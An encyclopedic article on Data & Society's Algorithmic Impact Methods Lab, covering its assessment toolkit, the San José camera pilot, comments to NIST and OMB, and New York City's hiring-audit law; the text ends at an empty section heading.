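# The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab in US and EU policy debates on AI impact assessment

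## The lab and what it means by an impact assessment

The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab (AIMLab) is a project of the Data & Society Research Institute, an independent nonprofit in New York that studies the social effects of data-driven technology. The lab develops methods for algorithmic impact assessments, which are studies of how an automated system, such as a program that screens job applicants or a camera that monitors a street, is likely to affect the people who live with it. Lawmakers in the US and the EU have been writing rules that call for these assessments, and the institute has advised them on what the rules should contain. Some of that advice predates the lab, whose job was to show that the assessments could be done in practice.

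Data & Society (2023) announced the lab on May 10, 2023, arguing that nobody could measure what automated decisions do to people, and so nobody could hold the systems' builders responsible. It also feared that large technology companies would fill the gap with their own methods. Jacob Metcalf, who directed the institute's AI on the Ground program, told the news site Semafor that several state and federal bills would require assessments that no one knew how to do. If the bills passed before tested methods existed, he said, companies would "grade their own homework". The Open Society Foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment helped fund the lab.

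Tamara Kneese, who had worked on green software at Intel and taught media studies, took over day-to-day leadership in July 2023. Data & Society (2023) named Kneese senior researcher and project director, alongside Metcalf, qualitative researcher Ranjit Singh and participatory methods specialist Meg Young. An early version of the lab's web page, Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, listed seven pilot projects, including ones on data centers and algorithmic wage discrimination. Three became full case reports. The lab's newest product is a toolkit, dated May 2026, that other organizations can use to run assessments themselves.

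### The environmental model

An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented study of what a system does, or is likely to do, to people, communities and the environment in which it operates. The idea comes from the US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, which requires federal agencies to assess the likely effects of a big project, such as a highway or a pipeline, before it goes ahead. In *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up*, Moss, Singh and colleagues (2021) point out that members of Congress did not need to understand coal ash or lead in soil to write that law. Congress created the duty to assess, environmental scientists worked out how to do it, and the public got a document it could dispute. Moss and colleagues want a similar "algorithmic impact statement" for software, which would record the methods and the expected effects so that outsiders can dispute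 both.

The analogy is imperfect. People along a highway's route know they are affected, but Moss and colleagues concede that an algorithm's harms fall unevenly, often appear only once the system is in use, and may be visible only in the aggregate. Software also changes faster than a highway does. In one of the lab's own pilots, the product changed substantially twenty minutes before the first workshop.

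The essay accompanied a longer report, Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, by Emanuel Moss, Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Ranjit Singh, Madeleine Clare Elish and Metcalf. The five compared impact assessments in fields such as the environment, human rights and privacy, and found ten components common to all of them.

| Component | What the designers of an assessment have to settle |
|---|---|
| Sources of legitimacy | Which law or accepted norm gives the assessment its authority |
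| Actors and forum | Who answers for the system, and to what body |
| Catalyzing event | What triggers an assessment, such as a permit application or a purchase |
| Time frame | Whether the work happens before launch, during use or afterwards, and how long it may take |
| Public access | How much of the process and the paperwork outsiders can see |
| Public consultation | How outsiders can give their views |
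| Method | How assessors gather and weigh evidence |
| Assessors | Who does the work: the developer, a hired firm or an independent party |
| Impact | Which effects count, and how to measure them |
| Harms and redress | What people suffer, and what remedy they can get |

According to the report, none of the algorithmic assessments that governments had proposed or adopted by 2021 dealt adequately with all ten. But the report declined to recommend a process of its own, on the grounds that no single one would suit every application and that affected communities should help with the design. This is awkward for legislators, who have to put a definite procedure into a bill. The essay by Moss and colleagues goes a little further, advising lawmakers to require assessments and to foster measurement practices that industry does not wholly control. They think some self-assessment is inevitable, and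 they worry most about companies choosing the metrics.

*Assembling Accountability* distinguishes impacts from harms. An impact is a construct that people have to define in measurable terms before an institution can act on it, while a harm is what happens to somebody. In a hiring algorithm, the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, and the harm is that a woman unfairly does not get the job. An assessor who tracks the error rates may not be tracking the harm.

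Facial recognition is the report's main example of how measurements can miss harms. A false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, and accuracy figures give some indication of that risk. But a system that matches every face correctly can still frighten people away from a demonstration, and error rates don't measure that harm. Data & Society calls this the specification dilemma: a system can cause harm whether or not it works as specified. In practice, this means that assessors identify the harms before they choose the measures.

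### How the toolkit works

Data & Society wrote the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) with the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies, and based it on 18 months of pilots. The toolkit is mainly for city staff considering adopting an AI system, and it divides the assessment into four steps.

Outreach comes first. Following Data & Society's *Outreach Plan*, staff name the system and list the groups that seldom have a say in their technology decisions. They then identify the system's technique, such as computer vision or risk scoring, and search for earlier evidence that the technique works less well for some people. They use what they find to choose at least three groups to consult, and look for organizations that already represent them. The ideal partner has paid staff, direct ties to its members and some interest in policy.

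Each group then attends two sessions. One is a 90-minute introduction to AI, kept fairly general so that the presenters do not suggest the concerns they hope to collect. The other covers the system itself. In the sample agenda, Data & Society's *Session 2 Run of Show*, city staff explain the technology in five to seven minutes and a facilitator asks for first reactions. The group discusses hopes, concerns and expectations for fifteen minutes each. The questions about expectations cover how the city should use the data, who may see it, how long the city may keep it, and what protection community members would want.

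In the third step, staff analyze the notes and recordings to find the questions, worries and personal experiences that participants shared, which become priorities for later measurement. The agenda adds a session where the groups can correct the analysis. Staff then fill in a report template, and the institute recommends that they publish the report and send it to participants.

The method works best early, ideally while a project is still an idea. *Gear Shift* (Young, Fox and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that the best time for public input on government purchasing is before procurement begins. Necessary expenses include interpreters, gift cards for participants, a fee for each partner organization, food and, if possible, childcare.

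Many assessments compare a system's technical performance across demographic groups, which takes specialists that a small city department does not employ. *Start Here*, the guide's opening document from Data & Society, assumes that such a department can still learn a good deal by talking with the people the system will affect. These conversations can also happen before the system is deployed, whereas statistical evaluation mostly needs data from a system in use, and by then it may already have harmed people.

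The toolkit gives a good example of a measure that misses the harm: a health insurance algorithm that used patients' past spending to estimate their medical need. Black patients were sicker than white patients at the same level of spending, so the algorithm systematically underestimated Black patients' needs. The toolkit also suggests that patients' groups would probably have raised the right questions if the insurer had explained the algorithm beforehand. That is a guess, because the groups would have had to spot the problem with using cost as a proxy, which is easier to see in hindsight.

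The institute openly states that the method does not quantify the changes a system causes. In 2023 it had promised that the lab would show that measuring these impacts is possible. Three years later, the lab delivered a way to decide what to measure. An agency that stops after the workshops will know what residents fear and hope for, but not how often the system fails or for whom.

By September 2024 the team had become uneasy with the word "assessment" and had begun to think of its work as "impact engagement", as it explained in Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024). Nearly every pilot had taken longer than expected because the team had to win the trust of both the organization and the residents. Residents in one city wanted to learn about AI for their own purposes, not only to evaluate a system on the city's behalf. The team also had no final say over what its partners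 did, worried about rubber-stamping harmful systems, and would not certify any system as safe. The 2026 toolkit still has "assessment" in its title, and "Impact Engagement Toolkit" appears only in the copyright line.

### The San José pilot

In July 2023 the city council of San José, California, directed staff to find out whether object detection, software that recognizes and labels things in images, could help enforce the city's 72-hour limit on street parking. Between December 2023 and July 2024 the city collected footage from vehicle-mounted cameras, mainly in its District 10, and tested four vendors' software on it. The targets included potholes, illegal dumping, blocked bike lanes, and tents and vehicles that people were living in.

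According to The Star's *This US city is using AI to detect homeless camps* (2024), Khaled Tawfik, the head of San José's information technology department, said that residents make thousands of calls a year about vehicles that look abandoned. He said the city wanted to know which vehicles had people inside so that it could send outreach workers. The City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* forbade using the footage to identify individuals or investigate immigration status. It also ruled out active monitoring for law enforcement, but police could request stored footage.

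The city's digital privacy office had already brought in the lab to consult community organizations. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, report that the residents they heard from worked mainly for immigrant rights, while the city itself contacted organizations representing homeless people. Participants wanted safer roads, but many feared that the city would use the detections to punish people living in vehicles instead of helping them. They asked what the technology was for, and they asked about problems that cameras could not fix, such as rents, waiting lists for shelters and the shortage of mental health care.

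In March 2024, while the assessment was still under way, Todd Feathers reported on the pilot in a front-page Guardian story. The public reacted furiously. Planetizen's *San Jose Is Training AI to Identify Homeless Camps* (2024) reports that the city's housing department and nonprofits that help homeless people told the Guardian they had not been involved. This seems to conflict with Young and Kneese's account, though both could be true, since an organization may be invited to join a project and still have no part in it. Even so, the people with the most at stake were evidently not central to the consultation.

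The city then shifted its focus from detecting encampments and lived-in vehicles to road safety. Young and Kneese attribute the change mostly to the Guardian article. They write that it raised many of the residents' concerns and was better at getting the city to respond. City staff told them that a public assessment, or one posted earlier, could have answered some of the concerns in the article in advance.

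The city may also have had more practical reasons for dropping encampment detection. The US Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary of the city's own status report, cites limited capacity and privacy concerns. The software found potholes with a true positive rate of 97 percent, but its accuracy on lived-in vehicles was 12.5 percent, which probably made that detection easier to give up. It is unclear how completely the city gave it up, since Dorsey (2025), in *San Jose pilot program using AI to detect roadway obstructions*, still listed lived-in vehicles among the things the program was meant to keep off the roads.

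Consultation continued in the next phase, with an emphasis on bike lanes and outreach to cycling groups. Lizzette Arias of US Ignite, a nonprofit working on the project, reports that residents who answered a survey accepted this use of AI as long as humans oversee it. But the goal Arias describes is an automated process in which no human needs to check what the software detects.

The pilot is decent evidence that residents without technical training can foresee the objections to a system before they appear in the press. It cannot show that an assessment changes what a city does, because the workshops, the bad press and the poor accuracy all gave the city reason to make the same decision, and the fullest account comes from the people who ran the assessment.

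The lab's other two pilots got no front-page coverage and had less effect. In South Africa, 27 participants, including survivors, social workers and police officers, tested Zuzi, a chatbot for survivors of gender-based violence. They pointed out that an abuser might read the conversation on a shared phone, and that advice to "talk to someone you trust" assumes the survivor has such a person. The nonprofit behind Zuzi promised modest improvements but made no formal changes during the assessment, according to Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report* (2025). In San Francisco, 28 students tested Zenith, a commercial chatbot offering tarot readings and relationship advice, and raised concerns about privacy and emotional dependency. According to Data & Society's *Pilot 3 Case Report* (2025), the company treated the exercise as free user testing, although the product manager valued having the risks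 documented for arguments with management. The lab's most important conclusion for policy rests on only three cases. It concludes that findings influence an organization when something outside the assessment, such as a legal mandate or the press, forces it to respond.

### Who signed what

The institute, not the lab, signed most of the policy documents: the comments to US agencies, the response to the Algorithmic Accountability Act and the papers on the EU AI Act written with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). Several predate the lab. The main publications on assessment itself divide as follows.

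- **June 2021, institute:** *Assembling Accountability*, by Moss, Watkins, Singh, Elish and Metcalf.
- **June 29, 2021, institute:** the companion essay by Moss, Singh, Watkins and Metcalf, which faults both the draft EU rules and the Algorithmic Accountability Act for letting companies attest to their own compliance.
- **May 10, 2023, institute:** the announcement of the lab, with statements by Metcalf and the executive director, Janet Haven.
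- **September 18, 2024, lab:** the essay on "impact engagement", signed by the AIMLab team.
- **June 25, 2025, institute:** *Gear Shift*, by Young with Sarah Fox, Vinhcent Le and Oscar J. Romero Jr.
- **October 29, 2025, lab:** the account of the San José pilot, by Young and Kneese.
- **May 2026, lab:** the toolkit, under the names of Data & Society and the GovAI Coalition.

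## The case against relying on technical audits

A month after announcing the lab, Data & Society told the US government that audits alone would not protect people from harmful software. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, had asked for views on how to hold AI developers accountable. Serena Oduro, Ranjit Singh and Jacob Metcalf replied on June 12 in *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration’s Request for Comment* (2023). They began by defining three words that people tend to use interchangeably. They wanted the law to require public documentation, impact assessments and means of redress.

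In their usage, an audit studies how a system functions within its own parameters. The auditor checks the system against a benchmark fixed in advance, such as a developer's claim, a contract, a published standard or a researcher's ethical or scientific criteria. An assessment examines the system's consequences outside those parameters. It also needs a benchmark, such as human rights, environmental sustainability or a community's expectations of fairness. A certification is an independent body's statement that a system has met its published criteria.

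An employer might use a program to score applicants for warehouse jobs from 0 to 100, then interview everyone who scores above 70. The vendor claims that the program treats men and women alike, and an auditor checks this. The auditor finds that 300 of 600 men (50 percent) and 180 of 400 women (45 percent) scored above 70. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.9. In US employment practice a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so the program passes. But the program might also deduct points for gaps in a work history, which would shut out people who have been ill. The audit would miss this because it tested only the claim about sex.

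A certification might show the employer that the vendor repeats the test every year and documents its training data. This makes buying easier, since employers can demand the certificate and vendors know what they have to build. But it does not help the applicant who has been ill unless the criteria happen to cover gaps in employment, and it does not address whether this employer should be scoring people at all.

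An assessment would start with the applicants. A job center might report that people returning from sick leave never get interviews, and recruiters might admit that they never open an application scored below 70, even though the vendor tells them to review these too. But a few conversations cannot establish how many people lost an interview this way. To estimate that, the assessors would need to analyze the scores, which is something like an audit.

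Data & Society accepts that audits and impact assessments each have their uses, and expects audit results to feed into assessments. It also maintains that audits "will always be a largely technical exercise", which is partly true because of how it defines them. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more broadly, to include studies of a system's effects on wider society. The policy brief *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise* (Oduro and Kneese, 2024) presents one set of audits as a model. In these large studies, supported by the US housing department, researchers and community groups exposed discrimination against Black home buyers and tenants. The institute objects to a narrower kind of audit, one that tests software against terms set by its maker or a standards body.

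### Harms that nobody specified

Across several documents, the institute argues roughly that software does its harm in use, so a test of the model alone will miss some of it. A test within the system's own parameters also cannot find a harm that nobody specified, so whoever picks the measures decides, in practice, what counts as harm. The institute therefore wants the people affected to help choose the measures, and the results to be public.

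Oduro and Kneese support the claim that harm arises in use with Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe's analysis of two self-driving car crashes. Federal investigators had found that both cars had appropriate safety functions. The human operators used them rarely or hesitantly. An engineer could reply that designing controls people will use is also engineering, and that a better technical test would include the driver. But an engineer who says this mostly concedes the point, because a test that includes the driver is what the institute means by sociotechnical evaluation, which studies a technical system together with the people and institutions around it.

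Open-ended methods are needed to find harms that no one has specified in advance. The brief describes researchers at the University of Washington who recorded their own use of generative AI (programs that produce text or images) for several months to find out how accessible it was. They found subtle prejudice against disabled people in some of the results. A checklist for developers would probably not have covered this, and the NTIA comment criticizes checklists and closed questionnaires for this reason.

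Users miss problems too. A rejected applicant can't see their own score or anyone else's, and individuals can't see a ratio of 0.6 between their group and another. In San José, a test rather than a workshop showed how seldom the software recognized lived-in vehicles. Tests can also find problems their designers didn't have in mind. An analyst who breaks down the rejections by every field on the application form could find the penalty for gaps by chance, if somebody had kept the data.

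The institute concedes much of this. In 2024 it told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, that assessments that ignore human experience are not useful, but that relying solely on human experience makes it hard to engage with the technical choices behind a bad outcome. Oduro and Kneese likewise write that they do not mean to devalue technical work. On this reading, the institute objects to relying on technical tests alone, a more modest position than some of its language suggests and an easier one to defend.

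### Who picks the measures

In its NTIA comment, Data & Society returned to its 2021 concern about companies choosing the metrics. It argued that developers left to themselves can disclose selectively, or publish documentation that interests other developers but tells the public little about harm. A regulator who deals only with developers may come to depend on them to define and measure impacts. Hiring outside auditors only partly solves the problem, because an auditor who needs a good reputation in the industry has a reason to be lenient. The institute suggests paying auditors from other sources or from pooled funds.

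A regulator might answer that numbers at least allow comparison and enforcement. An official can fine a company whose ratio falls below 0.8. It is much less clear what the official should do with a report that applicants find a program humiliating, or with two reports on the same program that have different conclusions because they were based on consultations with different people. Companies could also fairly complain if they had no way to know beforehand what would count as a failure.

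The best reply is that participation can come before measurement instead of replacing it. If applicants object to a penalty for gaps in their work history, an auditor can count how many people it excludes, and a regulator can set a limit. The comment's call for norms to be agreed beforehand supports this approach, though an official could not set a limit from some of its examples, such as "social and historical justice". The comment gives no procedure for turning what people report into a threshold, but it does ask the government to fund research on assessment methods, including how to make them participatory.

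### Who takes part, and who pays

The comment outlines a federal agency that would receive developers' documentation and publish parts of it. The agency would require substantial consultation with people a system might affect, and would make developers change a system's design or use where that could reduce harm. Companies would have to commit to publication from the start so that they could not withhold assessments that made them look bad.

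Consultation has a weakness in that the people who turn up may not speak for those who don't. Homeless people, for example, were not central to the San José workshops. Oduro and Kneese recommend crowdsourced audits, in which many users donate data for researchers to analyze, but those users also choose whether to take part. One person who has been ill can point out the program's penalty for gaps in work history without being typical, but it matters a great deal whether participants are typical if the same meeting is to decide whether the employer may use the program.

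Participation also takes money and time. NTIA had asked whether accountability measures might unduly burden American innovation and competitiveness. The institute's answer discussed poor assessments and industry capture but did not address the burden. Elsewhere in its comment, the institute borrows legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that early assessment lets builders head off risks "before they become too costly to correct". This is plausible, but the comment gives no figures to support it.

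The 2024 brief recommends that federal agencies hire humanities and social science specialists without requiring technical skills, and that they make vendors show they have done sociotechnical evaluations. Both measures would add to the cost. The institute itself had not settled whether the benefits justify the expense. In 2023 it asked the government to fund research on the social and economic value of audits and impact assessments, in the same document that called for a legal duty to conduct assessments. Asking for both is defensible if the harms are already serious, as the institute believes, but the uncertainty about benefits makes the case for mandatory assessment weaker than the case against relying on audits.

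### The advice to NIST

In January 2023, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST's web page of the same name describes as voluntary guidance. Under the framework's four functions, organizations set up a process for handling risks (govern), identify them in context (map), analyze them (measure) and act on them (manage). Data & Society had a small role in preparing it. A NIST workshop program (2022) lists the institute's Brittany Smith as moderator of the panel on the "manage" function. NIST took written comments on two drafts in 2022, according to a NIST timeline (2021), but it is unclear whether Data & Society sent any.

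An executive order by President Biden had told NIST to write a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework. On February 2, 2024, Oduro, Metcalf, Singh, Briana Vecchione and Meg Young submitted Data & Society's *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST’s Assignments* (2024). The first of its seven requests is to keep and expand the framework's sociotechnical focus. Older methods could catalog a system's effects on a known group in a known setting, but a general-purpose model has no fixed set of users. The institute therefore wanted broader definitions of harm, a wider range of experts, and continuing feedback from the people affected.

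The comment expresses the most skepticism about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks for scoring AI systems. It acknowledges that benchmarks can rank systems against each other, but argues that a high score on a general test reveals little about whether a system suits the job at hand, and that developers who aim at the score may make it meaningless. The underlying data can also be bad. The comment cites bigoted labels in ImageNet, a well-known image collection, and mugshots of minors in NIST's own face recognition tests. It particularly opposes using benchmark scores to decide which products can enter the market.

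The institute views red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, more favorably. It thinks the method works best when testers know what kind of flaw they are looking for and outside groups have access to the system. Red-teaming should accompany impact assessments, external audits and public consultation, and the company needs the resources to fix what the testers find. Anyone can take part, since people talk to these models in ordinary language, but someone still has to sort the reports and decide which flaws matter.

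In the comment, the institute argued that the main obstacles to audits are economic and organizational, and asked "who gets to audit whom and under what circumstances?" An auditor working for a customer usually needs data from the developer, and few contracts or laws guarantee it. NIST cannot demand access, so the institute asked it to draft model arrangements that others could adopt. The institute also suspected that practice would resolve the technical difficulty of explaining what models do. It gave no evidence for this assumption, which matters because an auditor with full access to a system that nobody can interpret still cannot explain its decisions.

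NIST released its generative AI profile on July 26, 2024. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an unofficial guide, lists twelve risks that the profile covers. Some, such as dangerous content and false statements, appear in a model's output. Others, including environmental impacts, harmful bias and "human-AI configuration" (how people interact with a system and how far they rely on it), fit the broad view of harm that the institute wanted. This overlap does not prove that the comment persuaded anyone, since NIST had already described AI systems as "inherently socio-technical" in its framework a year earlier. The profile also left open who may audit whom, because it is voluntary and developers do not have to let auditors in.

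The framework's future became uncertain in July 2025, when the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. In August 2026, the online version of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) carried a notice that a revision was in progress, and still included the sentence about AI's socio-technical nature. The instruction concerned the framework, but the profile's entries on bias, information integrity and the environment cover largely the same topics that NIST was told to remove.

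In April 2026 NIST published a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure. In July it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Exclusive data should make it harder for developers to train their models on the test, which addresses part of the institute's complaint about benchmarks. A good grade does not establish that a model is fit for a particular hospital or hiring office.

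### New York City's hiring audits

The NIST comment cited a study of New York City's Local Law 144 as part of its evidence on who may audit whom. The law, in force since July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission an independent audit every year, post the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates the same kind of ratio as in the warehouse example, by race and by sex. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 a day.

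The city's rules cover a tool only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions. They would cover the warehouse employer with a strict cutoff at 70, but not a competitor that used the same program and described the score as one consideration among several. Employers decide for themselves whether the rules apply, with what Metcalf called "almost unlimited discretion", according to NYSSCPA, the state's society of accountants.

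*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster et al., 2024), a study by researchers at Cornell, the institute and Consumer Reports, tested how the law worked for job seekers. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers verified the students' findings and wrote to the employers to catch anything the students had missed.

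| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Employers with a posted audit | 18 of 391 |
| Employers with a posted notice to applicants | 13 of 391 |
| Employers with both | 11 |
| Employers that replied and said the law did not apply to them | 23 of 26 |
| Published ratios below 0.8 | 9 of 386 |

The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it leans toward professional jobs. The list also included employers already known to have posted audits, which if anything raises the count. And the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

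The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. They may have used no such tool, decided that theirs was exempt, or hidden the report on a large website. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell a violation from an exemption. The high ratios are also hard to interpret. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a low one could help a plaintiff in a federal discrimination suit, which may cost far more than the city's fine. This is a problem for the institute's own demand for public disclosure, since a duty to publish gives companies a reason to conceal bad results or avoid learning about them.

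For the companion study, Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners. The interviewees struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The researchers also blame industry lobbying for narrowing the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered themselves exempt. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave open whether an auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe problems with data quality and demographic coverage that they encountered while working at an auditing firm.

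Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the city had found one possible violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17.

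The New York findings are mainly evidence of flaws in the law's design, and only weak evidence against audits themselves. If employers can declare themselves exempt, they could avoid an impact assessment as easily as an audit. Gaps in the audits do give the institute's wider argument some support. The audits cover race and sex but not age or disability, so a tool that marked down everyone over 50 could pass. Employers could also omit any group that made up less than 2 percent of the data, and a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

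The remedies in *Null Compliance* are more technical than the institute's general position suggests. Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any tool that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, whatever the employer claims to do with it. They would put every report in one public repository in a standard format. They also suggest a legal minimum for the ratio, though they accept that it would be arbitrary and blunt.

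## US rules for federal agencies and the Algorithmic Accountability Act

New York City let employers decide whether its hiring law applied to them, but the federal government was stricter with its own agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies operate, listed uses of AI that it presumes to be risky. It told agencies to take certain precautions, including an impact assessment, or stop using the systems. On paper, the institute got the mandatory assessments it had asked NTIA for, but only for software that the government itself uses.

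OMB published a draft memo on November 1, 2023. Sorelle Friedler and Brian J. Chen commented on it in Data & Society's *Response to the Request for Comments* (2023) on December 5, the deadline. The Biden administration issued the final memo, M-24-10, in March 2024. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

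Friedler, then a senior policy fellow at the institute, had already contributed to the Biden memo as a White House science official. In that role, Friedler had also co-written the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 white paper on protecting people from harmful automated systems. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, a history of the two memos by Friedler and Selbst (2025), lists these roles in a note. The article is therefore well informed, but it isn't a neutral judgment of the Biden memo's merits.

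### How the memos work

Under the Biden administration's memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an agency checks each system against a list of uses that OMB presumes to affect people's rights or safety. These uses include controlling dams, screening tenants, predicting who will commit another crime and detecting benefit fraud. The agency's chief AI officer can exempt a system, but only after a documented assessment of its risks. Friedler and Chen liked the list because it spares agencies from studying dangers that are already well known, writing that "OMB has already conducted the risk assessment on their behalf."

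The agency must follow minimum practices for every system the presumption covers. It must write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the people it will affect most, the ways it could fail and the quality of its data. The agency tests the system in conditions close to real use, and an office that did not help build it reviews the results. After launch, the agency monitors the system, with a human review at least once a year. If the system affects people's rights, the agency must also check whether it performs worse for some demographic groups, consult affected communities and notify people of decisions against them. Where practicable, it must offer a human review and a way to opt out.

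An agency that could not meet the minimum practices by December 1, 2024 had to stop using the system, unless OMB gave it an extension of up to a year or its chief AI officer granted a waiver. The officer can waive a practice that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Agencies also publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. The minimum practices do not bind intelligence agencies, and a person harmed by a system that breaks the rules has no claim under the memo.

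### What the institute asked for

Friedler and Chen supported most of the draft, especially the duty to stop using systems that fail. They objected mainly to its loopholes, arguing that agencies hardly needed a broad power to waive practices that already came with qualifiers such as "where appropriate". They named six practices that nobody should be able to waive: the impact assessment, real-world testing, ongoing monitoring, mitigation of new risks, steps to advance equity and fairness, and monitoring for discrimination. Surprisingly, the list omits consultation with affected groups, which the institute relies on heavily elsewhere.

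| The institute's request | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the duty to stop using systems that fail | Kept | Kept, but small pilots are exempt from the practices |
| Make six practices impossible to waive | No; an agency can waive any practice | No; same test for waivers |
| Justify waivers practice by practice | Partly: a written finding for each system, with a public summary | Same |
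| Delete "to the extent practicable" from the consultation duty | Deleted | Agencies need only offer a way to give feedback, "where appropriate" |
| Require data minimization | No | No |
| Require explanations of adverse decisions | No; a footnote describes good ones | No; footnote gone |
| Count simple statistical models as AI | Yes | Yes |
| Publish assessment results | Partly: the inventory gives details of risks | No set content; OMB decides what the inventory includes |

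OMB mostly accepted clarifications and rejected limits on agencies' discretion. It left intact the waiver power of chief AI officers, who have to oversee compliance and also advocate for AI within their agencies. Some waivers can be justified, since an emergency agency might need software to map hurricane damage before anyone could finish an impact assessment. But "critical agency operations" could cover far more than emergencies, and the institute's other request, a separate risk assessment for each waived practice, would still have allowed emergency waivers.

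Friedler and Chen also asked in their comment that agencies tell people the main reasons for a decision against them. OMB's draft had described exact explanations as "often not technically feasible". They replied that US lenders already have to give specific reasons when they turn someone down, even if AI informed the decision, and that free software can estimate how much each input contributed to a result. This argument is convincing for a loan model with twenty inputs, but less so for a chatbot that processes a whole case file. OMB softened "often not" to "may not be" and added no new duty to explain.

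Friedler and Selbst suggest two reasons why the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) left privacy largely out of the memo. Some officials believed that the Privacy Act of 1974 already protected privacy well enough, and the OMB office that handles privacy did not lead work on the memo.

Some of the final wording closely matches the comment's. OMB added adoption matching to its list, and it extended an entry on "deciding" immigration status to "deciding or providing risk assessments", exactly as Friedler and Chen had proposed. This may reflect the comment's influence, but OMB received more than 200 submissions, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), and the institute had allies. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, also told OMB that agencies should publish waivers and impact assessments in their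 inventories (CDT, 2023). The following month, CDT's *Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Agency Use* (2024) cited the institute's comment alongside its own and several others.

OMB moved away from the institute's position on how much AI must influence a decision to be covered. The draft list covered AI that would "control or meaningfully influence" a decision, and Friedler and Chen wanted to keep this wording because a human usually makes the final decision. OMB changed "meaningfully" to "significantly" and told agencies to consider whether the AI's output was "a principal basis" for the decision. M-25-21 puts the principal-basis test into the list itself. An agency can therefore use a milder version of New York's loophole by describing a risk score as just one of the things an officer considered.

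Friedler and Chen also wanted the same safeguards for software that agencies buy and projects they fund. Both memos cover purchased AI, and OMB later issued separate rules on contracts. But M-24-10 only encourages agencies to consider the practices when they award grants, so a city police department could spend federal money on a system that a federal agency would have to stop using.

### The Justice Department's inventory

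The Justice Department had reported only four uses of AI in an earlier inventory. Friedler and Chen pointed out that the department had omitted facial recognition services that federal auditors knew it was using. It had also omitted PATTERN, its own tool for estimating a federal prisoner's risk of reoffending, which can affect who gets out early.

PATTERN relies on regression, an old statistical technique that uses past cases to set the weight given to each fact about a person. Friedler and Chen suspected that agencies were leaving out such tools because they seemed too simple to count as AI, and others because the agencies had bought them instead of building them. Neither distinction changes how a tool affects prisoners. The final memo settled the question of simplicity by stating that "no system should be considered too simple" to qualify.

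PATTERN therefore counts as AI under M-24-10, and predicting reoffending is on the list. The department has to assess the tool, test it in real use, compare its performance across demographic groups and consult people it affects, perhaps through prisoners' advocates. If it doesn't, it must get a waiver or an extension, or stop using the tool. Both memos exclude software that follows only rules written by people, so if officials replaced PATTERN's learned weights with points they chose themselves, the rules would not cover the new tool, even if it gave every prisoner the same score as PATTERN did.

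In its 2024 inventory, the Justice Department reported 240 uses of AI, 140 of them affecting rights or safety. This solved much of the problem of counting them. But Friedler and Selbst found that the department listed the key risks as "None" for every system in use that it had to assess, including biometric identification and ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire and can raise false alarms. The department had funded a study that described ShotSpotter's risks.

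The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 229 uses of AI, and it had extensions for almost all of the 145 that affected rights or safety. The assessments it had finished were thorough, and better than those of the other department, which had fewer extensions. For REACH VET, a model that identifies veterans at risk of suicide, the department warned that clinicians might rely too heavily on the score, that bias in the model could lead to unfair care, and that the model's performance was getting worse.

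The comment had proposed a long list of inventory questions that would make it harder for agencies to answer "None". Agencies would have to state how the system could fail, what error rates they found in the data, whom they consulted and what they changed as a result. Canada is more open and publishes its agencies' assessments directly. Officials there fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk score, and higher scores trigger stricter requirements. But Friedler and Selbst point out that a single score lets an agency offset one kind of risk with precautions against another, whereas each of OMB's practices is mandatory unless waived.

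### What changed in 2025

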